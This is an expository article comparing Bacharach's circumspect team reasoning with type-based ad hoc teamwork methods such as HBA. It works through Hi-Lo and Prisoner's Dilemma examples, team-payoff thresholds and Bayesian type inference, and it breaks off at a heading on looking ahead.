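# Circumspect team reasoning and type-based ad hoc teamwork

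## Choosing with a partner you have never met

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how an agent should act with a partner, human or program, when the result depends on both, they want the same result, and they have had no chance to agree on a plan. This is difficult because each wants to fit its choice to the other's but neither can see the other's choice before making its own.

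Two proposals for choosing with an unfamiliar partner look much alike. In circumspect team reasoning, proposed by the game theorist Michael Bacharach, a player does her part in whatever plan gives the group the best expected result, allowing for some chance that the others are not thinking as a group. In type-based ad hoc teamwork, a family of methods in artificial intelligence, an agent assigns probabilities to the types of partner it may have met and takes the action with the best expected payoff. A very small game can show why both were needed.

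### Hi-Lo

Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each chooses high or low. If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

| | Bob chooses high | Bob chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses high | 2 each | 0 each |
| Ann chooses low | 0 each | 1 each |

This game is called Hi-Lo. In the general version, there can be any number of options, two players who choose the same option always get equal payoffs, and matching on one particular option gives a higher payoff than matching on any other. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces the game to the economist Thomas Schelling and the name to Bacharach, who used it in talks in the mid-1990s.

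Standard game theory starts from the *best response*: the action with the highest expected payoff, taking the partner's behaviour as given. Let p be the probability that Bob chooses high. Ann then expects 2p from high and 1 − p from low, so high is her best response whenever p is above one third, and low whenever p is below it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others. High with high is a Nash equilibrium, and so is low with low, since a player who switched alone in either case would drop to zero. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, high one time in three. It pays each of them only two thirds on average, and nobody proposes it as the answer.)

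Gold and Colman use an argument from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that the uniquely rational combination of choices, if there is one, must be a Nash equilibrium. If reasoning singled out one combination, each player could foresee the other's part in it, and would stick to her own part only if it was a best response. In Hi-Lo, two combinations of choices meet this condition, and the standard assumptions don't determine which one is rational.

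Those assumptions are that each player maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, and that this fact and the payoffs are *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Ann should choose high if she thinks Bob is likely enough to choose it. All she knows about Bob is that he is rational, which means that he will choose high if he thinks she is likely enough to choose it. So she needs to know what he expects of her, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Each further step repeats the same condition without giving her a probability that Bob will choose high.

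Suppose Ann and Bob each confidently expect the other to choose low, for no particular reason. Each then chooses low, which maximises his or her own payoff given a belief that turns out to be true. Neither has broken any of the assumptions, even if all of this is common knowledge between them. Since the assumptions are compatible with both choosing low, no valid argument from them can end in "choose high". Gold and Sugden (2007) remark in *Theories of Team Agency* that many people find this incredible, but insist that it is true.

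Most people's first repair is to have Ann treat Bob's choice as a coin flip. She has no reason to expect one choice over the other, so she sets p at one half, expects 1 from high and one half from low, and chooses high. The arithmetic is correct, but Gold and Colman object that if the argument were good, Bob could use it too, and Ann could predict that he would. She would then have to expect high from him with certainty, which contradicts the one half she started from. This objection defeats the argument as a deduction from common knowledge of rationality. It doesn't apply to a player who has independent grounds for thinking that her partner picks at random, and that distinction will matter for machines, whose designers may well have such grounds.

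A second repair, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in their theory of how players select among equilibria, is an extra axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever one exists. This gets the right answer by assuming it. Harsanyi and Selten regarded the axiom as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up. The fact that high *stands out* doesn't help either, because that gives Ann a reason to choose high only if she already expects Bob to choose it.

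### What people do

Actual players have no such difficulty. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley had fifty-six Dutch students play two Hi-Lo games for money. In one game high paid ten times as much as low, and in the other the ratio of high to low was ten to nine. In each game, fifty-four of the fifty-six students (96 per cent) chose high.

The second game is more striking because the students chose high just as often, even though it was worth only slightly more than low. But we can learn little from the figures about how they reached that choice. In every Hi-Lo game, high is the best response to a partner who picks at random. Even when the payoffs are ten and nine, high has an expected payoff of 5, compared with 4.5 for low. A student who reasoned as a member of a pair would therefore have made the same choice as one who assumed the partner was picking at random.

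Separating the explanations requires other games. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments that tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory, which holds that players coordinate because they share beliefs about which option people lean towards before they reflect. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games in which a team reasoner would choose differently from a player responding to a partner who picks at random. The results did not fit the random-partner account, so it looks doubtful that people reason that way. It is less settled whether they use team reasoning, and the answer may well vary with the game.

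### Asking what we should do

Gold and Sugden locate the trouble in the question that each player asks. "What should I do?" has no determinate answer in Hi-Lo. "What should we do?" plainly has one, and a player who has answered it can go on to do her share. Their simplest version of team reasoning has four premises, which the members of a group can be thought of as agreeing to in an open meeting:

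1. We are the members of this group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, meaning that she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Each of us wants U to be as large as possible, where U is the *team payoff*, a number for how good each outcome is for the group as a whole.
4. One combination of actions makes U larger than any other combination does.

These imply that each of us should do her part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for U is the payoff that both players receive, which is 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if their choices differ. Only high with high maximizes U, so Ann chooses high. She doesn't need a value for p, because she compares combinations of actions and then does her part in the best one.

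Gold and Colman show that team reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning by a player who cares about her partner. Ann's and Bob's payoffs are equal in every cell of the table, so any weighted average of the two is the same number. A perfectly selfless Ann therefore faces the same two equilibria as a perfectly selfish one. Team reasoning has to change the unit that chooses, from the individual to the team.

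Gold and Sugden defend this inference on the grounds that it has the same form as the reasoning everybody accepts for one person, who lists her options, ranks the outcomes and takes the option that leads to the best one. If the group has only one member, the four premises reduce to that reasoning. The parallel is a persuasive reason to accept the step from the premises to the conclusion, but it doesn't help Ann with the second premise. Reasoning about means to an end has to start from some agent whose end it is, so it can't tell her whether to think as "I" or as "we". Some theorists have hoped to prove that rationality requires a player to identify with the group. Gold and Colman think the obstacles to this are probably insuperable, and look to morality for a reason instead. A sceptic can fairly say that team reasoning solves Hi-Lo only for players who already see themselves as a team. Perhaps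 most players of such a friendly game do, and for them it is a real solution.

The second premise also makes the method fail when the partner is a stranger. For Ann, the premise is "it is common knowledge among us that each of us identifies with the group." If she is only 95 per cent sure that Bob sees the two of them as a team, the premise is false and she can draw no conclusion from the argument, not even that she should play safe or choose low. The same happens when two options tie for best, because the fourth premise then fails. Bacharach's circumspect version deals with Ann's uncertainty by using a probability where the simple version requires certainty.

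### Machines among strangers

Computer scientists came to the same problem through engineering. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) ask the reader to imagine walking in a foreign park when someone falls off a bicycle and is badly hurt. Several passers-by run over, all wanting to help but without a plan. One of them should call an ambulance, another should check the victim's breathing, and another should look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they don't all speak the same language.

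*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate, without any prior arrangement, with partners it has never met. Stone and colleagues expected the problem to become pressing as robots and programs stayed in service longer. Rescue robots from different countries might meet at an earthquake, or a new trading program might have to work alongside old ones that nobody can alter any longer. In *zero-shot coordination*, a related problem, the agents also meet for the first time, but their designers all use the same known method and can count on one another to do so. An ad hoc agent has no such assurance, since different people may have made its partners at different times and for different purposes.

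Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two candidates. It starts with a pool of possible teammates, each of which can reach some minimum score as part of at least one team from the pool. The evaluator picks a task, draws a team that can do it, replaces one random member with the first candidate, and records the score. The evaluator then puts the second candidate in the same place, records that score, and repeats the process with new tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that kind of task and that pool. The candidates know in advance what the pool contains, though not which members they will get, and a high total does not guarantee that a candidate will do well with a partner from outside the pool.

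In this test the designer controls only one agent and has to take the others as they are. In an example from earlier work by Stone and Sarit Kraus, two agents take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine with three arms, and want the largest total payout between them. One of them, the teacher, knows what every arm pays on average and can pull any of them. The other, the learner, can pull only the two worse arms, doesn't know their averages, and always pulls whichever has paid best so far. Because the learner sees what the teacher's pulls pay, it may be worth giving up a turn on the best arm to show the learner which of the other two is better. The learner, as Stone and colleagues put it, "is what it is", so the problem is again to find a best response to its behavior, this time over many turns.

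If a partner's behaviour is fixed but unknown, the agent should find out what it is and respond as well as possible. Stone and colleagues compare a complete ad hoc player to someone with a toolbox, who has a tool for each class of teammate and a way to identify which class she is facing. This identification is usually probabilistic.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence comes in. It multiplies each hypothesis's *prior*, its probability before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results, called *posterior* probabilities, add up to one.

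A gardener finds a packet of bean seeds with no label. Three quarters of the packets on her shelf are old stock, of which half the seeds sprout, and a quarter are new stock, of which nine in ten sprout. Her prior for new stock is therefore 0.25. She plants one seed and it sprouts. Multiplying each prior by the chance of sprouting gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for new stock and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for old stock, which sum to 0.6. Her posterior for new stock is 0.225 / 0.6 = 0.375. Old stock is still more likely because she has three times as many packets of it. If she plants a second seed, the same calculation starting from 0.375 gives a posterior for new stock of about 0.52 if the seed sprouts and about 0.11 if it doesn't.

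An ad hoc agent can infer its partner's type from the partner's actions. But in a single round of Hi-Lo, Ann chooses before she has seen Bob do anything, so she must rely on her prior over his type.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure. An agent joins a team in progress with a list of the teams and tasks it might face, and it has already learned a policy for each entry. It starts with a prior over the list and updates it after every step. An exact update requires a full table of how the environment and the team behave, which is infeasible in a large environment, so Ribeiro and colleagues train a neural network on recordings of earlier encounters to estimate the posterior. The agent then blends its policies, weighting each by the current probability of its entry.

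Blending in this way differs from taking the action with the highest expected payoff. In Hi-Lo, suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to a partner who always chooses low and 0.4 to one who always chooses high. If the agent blends, it chooses low with probability 0.6 and high with probability 0.4, and its expected payoff is 0.68 a round. Always choosing high has an expected payoff of 0.8, because matching on high has twice the payoff of matching on low. Two methods can therefore choose differently from the same beliefs about a stranger.

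Circumspect team reasoning and type-based ad hoc teamwork both assign probabilities to the kinds of partner an agent may have met and use them to guide its choice. They come from separate literatures, and the similarity could be only mathematical. Bacharach's probability is that the partner *reasons* as a member of the team, while the probabilities in ad hoc teamwork are over several known ways the partner might behave. Are these the same method? And how reliable is an agent that uses either one when its partner fits none of the types it considers?

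## Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning

Simple team reasoning gives Ann no conclusion once she doubts, even slightly, that Bob sees the two of them as a team. Bacharach wanted a theory for people in her position, and he had in mind experiments on cooperation in which some people act for the group and others, in the same game, act for themselves. Bacharach (2006), in *Beyond Individual Choice*, called his solution circumspect team reasoning. He died before finishing the book, which Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden edited. Smerilli (2014), in *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning*, traces the idea to a 1999 paper in which Bacharach modelled teams whose members may fail to act as team members.

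### The schema

Gold and Sugden set the theory out as a schema, a fixed pattern of premises and conclusion. It begins with a group S, the people a team reasoner thinks of as "us". For Ann, S is herself and Bob. T is the set of people in S who actually identify with S. Each person in S belongs to T with probability ω (omega), where ω > 0, independently of the others. With two players, both belong to T with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². If ω is 0.95, these probabilities are 0.9025, 0.095 and 0.0025.

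A *protocol* names one action for every member of S, but only the members who turn out to be in T follow it. The rest do whatever they would have done anyway. Ann therefore has to rank protocols by their expected team payoff, not by the payoff if everyone complied. She calculates the team payoff, U, for every possible membership of T, multiplies each value by the probability of that membership, and adds up the results.

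This can change the plan itself. Suppose a cyclist falls off his bicycle and Ann and Bob are the only people nearby. Getting an ambulance is worth 10, and a second call adds nothing. Bob, who is wearing a first-aider's badge, could treat the cyclist instead, which is worth 4. Ann has no training, and anyone outside T walks on. If ω is 1, the best protocol is for Ann to call and Bob to treat, which is worth 14. At lower values of ω that protocol is worth 14ω, because each of them does the job with probability ω. A protocol in which both call is worth 10 times the chance that at least one of them does, or 10(2ω − ω²). This is better whenever ω is below 0.6. When ω is one half, both calling is worth 7.5 and dividing the work is worth 7, so Bob should call instead of giving first aid, even though Ann may well call too.

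The schema also depends on what the members of T know about one another. Ordinary common knowledge is too strong a requirement, since a person who has never thought of the group as "us" won't know what its members have in mind. Gold and Sugden use a weaker notion, *T-conditional common knowledge*. A proposition is T-conditional common knowledge if it is true, everyone in T knows it, everyone in T knows that any other person who is in T knows it, and so on. Their example is an underground political organisation with a cell structure, in which each member knows the identity of only a few others. New members swear an oath and learn that it is the same throughout the organisation. A member can't tell whether the man next to her on the tram belongs, but she knows that if he does, he has sworn the same oath and knows that, if she belongs, she has sworn it too.

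With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows for a protocol P:

1. I am a member of T.
2. It is T-conditional common knowledge that everyone in T identifies with S.
3. It is T-conditional common knowledge that everyone in T wants U to be as large as possible.
4. It is T-conditional common knowledge that P, and no other protocol, makes U largest, given what people outside T do.

Therefore I should choose my component of P.

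Every line of this reasoning can be true even if Bob is outside T. Ann's doubt about him now enters the calculation of P as the number ω. Because chance is now involved, "largest" means largest in expectation. The conclusion is also unconditional, whereas with best-response reasoning, Ann could conclude only what to do if she expected Bob to choose high.

The members of T identify with S, even though T contains the people they can count on. Gold and Sugden explain this from Bacharach's psychology. Identifying with a group is an individual's response to a situation and has to happen before a team exists, so she can't be identifying with the team. U therefore measures the good of everybody in S, and Ann still counts Bob's interests even if he never thinks of hers.

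### When everyone knows who is out

Bacharach called a related method *restricted team reasoning*. It applies when the members of T know exactly who is outside it. They take the outsiders' actions as fixed and choose the best combination of their own actions. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed a moral theory of this form, called cooperative utilitarianism, in 1980. He held that each of us should join with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best possible consequences, given what the non-cooperators do. In Regan's theory, S is all of humanity and U is the overall good.

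If Ann knows that Bob is outside T and will choose low, T consists of Ann alone, and the best she can do for the pair is to choose low as well. She doesn't need a probability to work this out. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, reports that Bacharach preferred the circumspect version because it is more general, since we often don't know for certain who will identify with the group, or what people who don't identify will do. Strictly, the circumspect version covers the restricted one only if each member can have her own probability, because a single ω for everyone can't describe a group in which Bob is certainly out and Carol certainly in. The restricted version is then the case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

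### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Gold and Sugden use these payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 8 each | Ann 0, Bob 10 |
| Ann defects | Ann 10, Bob 0 | 6 each |

Standard theory recommends that both defect. The game theorist Ken Binmore has said that anyone who derives cooperation from this game offers "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden accept his conclusion for a player who thinks as an individual. They reply that the table records what Ann and Bob each want as individuals, and that a person who thinks of herself as a member of a pair may want something different. U has to represent what she wants as a member of the pair.

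Let U be the average of the two payoffs. It is 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect, and 5 when one cooperates and the other free-rides. Gold and Sugden write these values as uC, uD and uF. Replacing the payoffs with U would not be enough to get cooperation if Ann and Bob still reasoned separately. They would then face a version of Hi-Lo, in which separate reasoning does not single out mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

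A player outside T thinks as an individual and defects. This leaves the members of T with three kinds of protocol to compare:

- If the protocol is for both to defect, U is uD for certain, because people outside T defect too.
- If it is for one to cooperate and the other to defect, U is uF when the designated cooperator is in T and uD when she isn't, so the expected value is ω·uF + (1 − ω)·uD.
- If it is for both to cooperate, the expected value is ω²·uC + 2ω(1 − ω)·uF + (1 − ω)²·uD.

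Substituting 8, 5 and 6 for the symbols gives 6 − 2ω + 4ω² for the value of both cooperating and 6 − ω for the value of one cooperating.

| ω | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Cooperation gives the pair a higher expected total than defection only when ω is above one half. If both players are in T, the pair gains 2 over mutual defection. If only one is, she cooperates alone and the pair loses 1. At ω = ½, the gain has probability one quarter and the loss has probability one half, so the expected gain and loss cancel. When ω is small, a cooperator usually meets a defector, which lowers the pair's total.

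The general rule compares the gain from joint cooperation, G = uC − uD, with the loss when one player cooperates alone, L = uD − uF. Both players should cooperate if ω²G is greater than 2ω(1 − ω)L, that is, if ω is greater than 2L/(G + 2L). Here G is 2 and L is 1, so the threshold is one half. Gold and Sugden give an equivalent formula and note that having one player cooperate and the other defect is never best when ω is above zero.

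If uF is at least as large as uD, a lone cooperator does the pair no harm and the threshold disappears. Suppose the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 10 to 14 and nothing else changes. The average payoff when one player free-rides is then 7, and the protocol in which both cooperate is worth 6 + 2ω. For every positive ω, this is more than both the 6 from mutual defection and the 6 + ω the pair can expect if only one of them is to cooperate.

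These are *ex ante* values, which Ann computes as though she did not yet know how either player would reason, so they include the case in which she herself fails to team reason. In fact she knows that she is team reasoning, and the *interim* value, which takes account of this, can favour a different protocol.

Bacharach used the model to explain the well-known finding that many people cooperate in one-off, anonymous Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. Gold and Sugden, citing David Sally's survey of experiments, put the usual rate of cooperation at 40 to 50 per cent. On Bacharach's account, people who see the game as a problem for "us" cooperate and the others defect. He thought this also explained why some people find it obvious that cooperating is rational, while others find it just as obvious that defecting is.

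The explanation fits a cooperation rate of 40 per cent only if L is small enough relative to G. If everyone in T cooperates and everyone else defects, the rate of cooperation is ω, so a rate of 40 per cent implies that ω is 0.4. In the game with payoffs of 8, 5 and 6, that is below the threshold of one half, so team reasoners should all have defected too. For cooperation to be the best protocol at an ω of 0.4, L has to be less than a third of G, which in this game requires a uF above about 5.3. The model therefore makes the risky prediction that the rate of cooperation should drop from ω to zero as ω falls through the threshold, so rates between zero and the threshold should not occur. An average over many different games, as in Sally's survey, can't test this prediction.

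### Hi-Lo with unreliable partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can say what a person outside T will do, because defecting gives an individual a higher payoff whatever the others do. Hi-Lo has no such action. Standard theory allows an individual reasoner to choose high or low, depending on what she expects others to do, so the phrase "given what people outside T do" has no definite content until we assume something about their choices. What T should do then depends on that assumption.

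Suppose first that people outside T always choose low, perhaps because it is the local custom or because they are old programs that nobody can change. If the protocol is for both to choose low, both do, and each gets 1. If the protocol is for both to choose high, they match on high when both are in T, match on low when neither is, and otherwise get nothing. The expected value is then 2ω² + (1 − ω)², which exceeds 1 only when ω is above two thirds. If the payoff is a for matching on high and b for matching on low, the threshold is 2b/(a + b). This is the same rule as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a gain of a − b when both are in T and a loss of b when only one is.

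The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of the two payoffs. When high pays ten times as much as low, the threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18, so a circumspect pair should try for high even if most people can't be relied on. When the payoffs are ten and nine, it is 18/19, or about 0.95. Bardsley's students chose high just as often at both ratios. But at ten and nine, a team reasoner who expected everyone outside T to choose low should have chosen high only if she thought nearly all the students were team reasoners too.

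Now suppose that people outside T choose at random, with equal chances. If both players are in T, high gives each of them 2 and low gives each of them 1. If only one is in T, her partner matches her half the time, so high gives 1 on average and low gives one half. If neither is in T, the protocol makes no difference. High is better whenever at least one player is in T, so it is the better protocol for every positive ω. Its expected payoff is higher than low's by ω in the game with payoffs 2 and 1, and by ω(a − b) in general.

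Between these cases, let q be the probability that a person outside T chooses high. Both players should aim for high if

ω + 2(1 − ω)q > 2b/(a + b).

With payoffs of 2 and 1 and q at one quarter, ω has to exceed one third. If q is at least one third, any positive ω is enough. High also becomes Ann's best response as an individual when q reaches one third. These two thresholds for q coincide because, if high is at least as good as low against people outside T, the presence of some team reasoners can only add to its advantage.

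When ω is one half, Ann should therefore choose high if the partners who don't team reason pick at random, and low if they always pick low. She needs to know how those partners behave as well as how many partners team reason. Gold remarks that we often don't know what people outside the team will do. This is a reason to prefer circumspect to restricted reasoning, but it is also a difficulty for circumspect reasoning, because premise 4 requires the members of T to share a view of what those people will do.

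The two-thirds threshold applies when the draws are independent, as with strangers whose ways of thinking are unrelated. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob are so alike that either both see the game as a problem for "us" or neither does. Neither can then be the only one in T, so the mismatch that made high risky can't occur. If people outside T always choose low, aiming for high is worth 2ω + (1 − ω) = 1 + ω, so it is better than aiming for low at every positive ω. People from the same town or profession might reasonably aim for high at a lower ω than strangers would.

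### What ω measures

Bacharach held that a person approaches a decision with a *frame*, the set of concepts she uses to think about it, and that she doesn't choose this frame. If "we" is among the concepts that come to mind, she identifies with the group and reasons as a member of it. Otherwise she reasons as an individual. For Bacharach, ω is a psychological fact, the probability that the "we" frame comes to mind.

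Bacharach compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Smerilli explains that some ways of seeing a thing combine easily, as when a person sees a mark as a triangle, as blue and as on the left. Others exclude each other at any one moment, and Bacharach thought this was true of "I" and "we". A team reasoner can still predict what an individual reasoner will do, which she must do to compare protocols, but only the group's reasons motivate her while she is in the "we" frame.

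Bacharach hypothesized that people tend to identify with a group when they notice that they depend on each other in a certain way. They both prefer one outcome to another, they can be sure of reaching the better one together but not alone, and individual reasoning could leave them with the worse one. Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma both fit this description, but he thought the effect less reliable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player may instead notice that the other could double-cross her. Bacharach never turned the hypothesis into a formula for ω, and in the 1999 paper he used the word "lacuna" for the lack of an account of where such probabilities come from.

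Gold draws attention to a footnote in which Bacharach separated two steps that his theory usually treats as one. There, ω is the product of v, the probability that a person identifies with the group, and p, the probability that someone who identifies goes on to team reason. If eight people in ten identify with the group but only three quarters of those team reason, ω is 0.6 rather than 0.8. In the Hi-Lo game in which everyone who doesn't team reason chooses low, that difference is enough to change the best protocol from high to low.

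The members of T also have to agree on the value of ω. Bacharach suggested that a person who comes to see a situation as a problem for "us" thereby gains some sense of how likely others are to see it the same way, and that this is how ω becomes common knowledge in T. This is plausible for rough impressions, but it is a strong assumption when everyone's value of ω has to fall on the same side of a threshold. In a game where the threshold is two thirds, Ann might feel that ω is about 0.7 while Bob feels that it is about 0.6. Each can work out a best protocol, but the two protocols differ, and neither is common knowledge between them. Premise 4 is then false, and the argument helps them no more than simple team reasoning helped Ann when she doubted Bob.

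### Valid, but for whom?

Bacharach claimed that the schema is valid. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Bacharach used a practical counterpart, in which a way of reasoning is valid if the choices it leads to tend to succeed, as measured by the payoffs, across some broad class of games. Here the payoffs are the group's. He claimed that if Ann identifies with the pair and wants U to be large, she acts rationally by doing her part in the best protocol.

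Bacharach did not claim that she ought to identify with the pair or to want any particular U. Regan thought that people are under such a requirement, but Bacharach could not have agreed without giving up his account of frames. A requirement to identify with a group would make sense only if people could decide to do so, and on his theory the "we" frame either comes to mind or doesn't. So he could say that the cooperator and the defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma are both right, just as a person who sees the duck and another who sees the rabbit can both be right. This makes the theory easier to defend, but like simple team reasoning it gives no guidance to a person wondering whether to think as "I" or as "we".

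Smerilli thinks Bacharach's theory is too rigid here. To fear a double-cross, a player has to imagine both that she will cooperate as a team member and that the other player will exploit this as an individual, but the theory does not let a person move between these two ways of thinking as she deliberates. Smerilli proposes a model in which people can vacillate between them. If Smerilli is right, a person who has found the best protocol may still abandon it, so ω has to be the probability that she carries it out.

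### Acting without assurance

Bacharach's circumspect team reasoners cooperate without any guarantee that the other player will. Simple team reasoning provides that guarantee, because it leads Ann to do her part only where it also leads Bob to do his, and she can work this out. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, observe that circumspect team reasoning preserves only part of this guarantee. Ann can be sure that anyone in T will follow the protocol, but she knows only the probability ω that Bob is in T.

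Following the best protocol can leave a player much worse off. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 14, and suppose that ω is 0.01. The best protocol is for both players to cooperate, so Ann, if she is in T, cooperates with a partner who is almost certain to defect. Her expected payoff is 0.08, whereas defecting would give her 6.08. Bob will probably get 14. Ann still cooperates because she wants U to be as large as possible, and the players' average payoff is a little higher than if both had defected.

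Bacharach was willing to accept such cases. Gold explains that Bacharach expected the group's objective to favour any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none, and to embody principles of fairness. He treated these conditions as hypotheses to test, and left open how a group would rank an outcome in which one member exploits another. He also thought group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements are prepared to die for the cause.

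Sugden disagrees. His theory is meant to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, and in it a person should not end up worse off for taking part. He builds this requirement into the reasoning itself, in a version that Gold and Sugden call mutually assured team reasoning. Ann does her part only if she has reason to believe that Bob identifies with the pair, accepts the same objective, and also reasons in the mutually assured way and acts on that reasoning. Bob must have reason to believe the same of her, and so on. In Sugden's sense, a person has reason to believe something if they can infer it from what they already accept, by rules of inference they also accept.

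Because the reasoning refers to itself, it can look circular. Gold and Sugden compare it to an international treaty. A country commits itself when it ratifies, but the commitment takes effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified. Assurance that others will do their part can come from public promises or from experience. If people in some place generally give directions to strangers who ask, each has evidence that the others can be relied on. Gold stresses that assurance is separate from endorsement, since someone may be confident that everyone else will do their part and still decide not to adopt this way of reasoning.

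Sugden's condition is attractive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Bob can profit from Ann's cooperation at her expense. Hi-Lo carries no such risk, because if Ann chooses high and Bob chooses low, both get zero. Yet the condition still applies, and on Gold's account of it, members don't team reason unless they are sure that they will all do their parts. If ω is 0.95 and neither Ann nor Bob counts this as sure, neither of them team reasons. Ann can't justify choosing high as a best response either, because her confidence that Bob identifies with the pair no longer gives her grounds for expecting him to choose high. On Bacharach's account, 0.95 is well above the two-thirds threshold, so both should choose high even if everyone outside T chooses low.

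## Type-based ad hoc teamwork: HBA and PLASTIC

To act on ω in Hi-Lo, Ann has to know what partners outside the team do, and Bacharach's theory gives her no way to find out. In type-based methods, the designers write down several complete rules of behaviour that a partner might be following. The agent then uses the partner's actions to judge which rule is most likely and how to respond, without needing a view about how the partner reasons.

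*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives this idea a general form called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced types to game theory in the 1960s, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose method values an action by its immediate payoff plus the best payoff that can follow.

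### Types as programs

Harsanyi devised types for games in which players lack information about one another. Each player has a type that fixes her payoffs and her way of playing, and only she knows it. Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows which types exist and how common each one is. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) notes that this assumption was controversial at the time. An agent that meets strangers can't rely on it, so the designer of an HBA agent supplies a list of guesses, called *user-defined types*, which may not include the partner's real type.

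In HBA, a type is a program that takes the history of the interaction so far and outputs a probability for each action the partner could take next. "Always choose low" is a type, and so is "repeat whatever the other player did last time". A program that learns also counts, because what it has learned depends only on the history. Because a type gives these probabilities for every possible history, the agent can plan for situations it has never been in with this partner.

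The game moves through a series of *states*, such as the positions of robots on a floor. In each state all the players act at once, each receives a payoff, and the next state follows, possibly with an element of chance. The players' payoffs can differ. HBA maximises the agent's own payoff, which in Hi-Lo equals the partner's.

### The two equations

With one partner, HBA first calculates how likely each type is:

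Pr(θ | h) = Pr₀(θ) × π(b₁ | h₁, θ) × π(b₂ | h₂, θ) × … × π(bₜ | hₜ, θ) ÷ Z

θ (theta) is a type on the list, h is the history so far, and Pr₀(θ) is the type's prior. The partner's actions so far are b₁, …, bₜ, and h₁, …, hₜ are the histories just before each action. The term π(b | h, θ) is the probability that type θ gives to action b after history h. Z is the sum of the same product over all the types on the list, which makes the posteriors add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with the partner's actions as the evidence. If there are several partners, the agent keeps a separate posterior for each.

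Next, the agent works out what each of its own actions is worth:

E(a, g) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | h) × Σ_b π(b | g, θ) × Q(a, b, g)

Q(a, b, g) = Σ_s′ N(s′ | s, a, b) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max_a′ E(a′, g′)]

The first line sums (Σ) over every type θ and every action b that the partner might take. E(a, g) is the expected long-run payoff from taking action a after g, a history that starts with the real history h and may continue with moves the agent imagines. Q(a, b, g) is the long-run payoff if the agent takes a while the partner takes b. In the second line, s is the latest state in g, s′ is a possible next state, and N is the probability of reaching it. The agent's immediate payoff is u, and γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later payoffs count. The extended history g′ is g with the two actions and the new state added, and max_a′ means that the agent then takes its best action.

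The agent sets g equal to the real history h, computes E for each action, and takes the action with the highest E. In large problems it can't compute E exactly, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had it simulate a sample of possible futures.

### Three types in Hi-Lo

In an example Hi-Lo game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the designer lists three types. They choose high with probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, and their priors are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

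Before the first round, the probability that the partner chooses high is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.545. The agent expects 2 × 0.545 = 1.09 from high and 0.455 from low, so it chooses high.

The partner chooses low, and both get nothing. This action had probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.5 under the three types. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.02, 0.285 and 0.15, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.455, gives the posterior.

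| Chance that the type chooses high | Prior | After one low | After a low, then a high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The probability that the partner chooses high in the next round is now about 0.24, below the one third needed for high to be the best response. The agent expects a payoff of 0.48 from high and 0.76 from low, so it switches to low. If the partner then chooses high, they fail to coordinate again. The partner now most resembles the type that picks at random, the probability of high rises to about 0.52, and the agent goes back to high.

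None of these types reacts to the agent's actions, and the agent sees its partner's choice regardless of its own. Looking further ahead would therefore not change its decisions.

### Looking ahead

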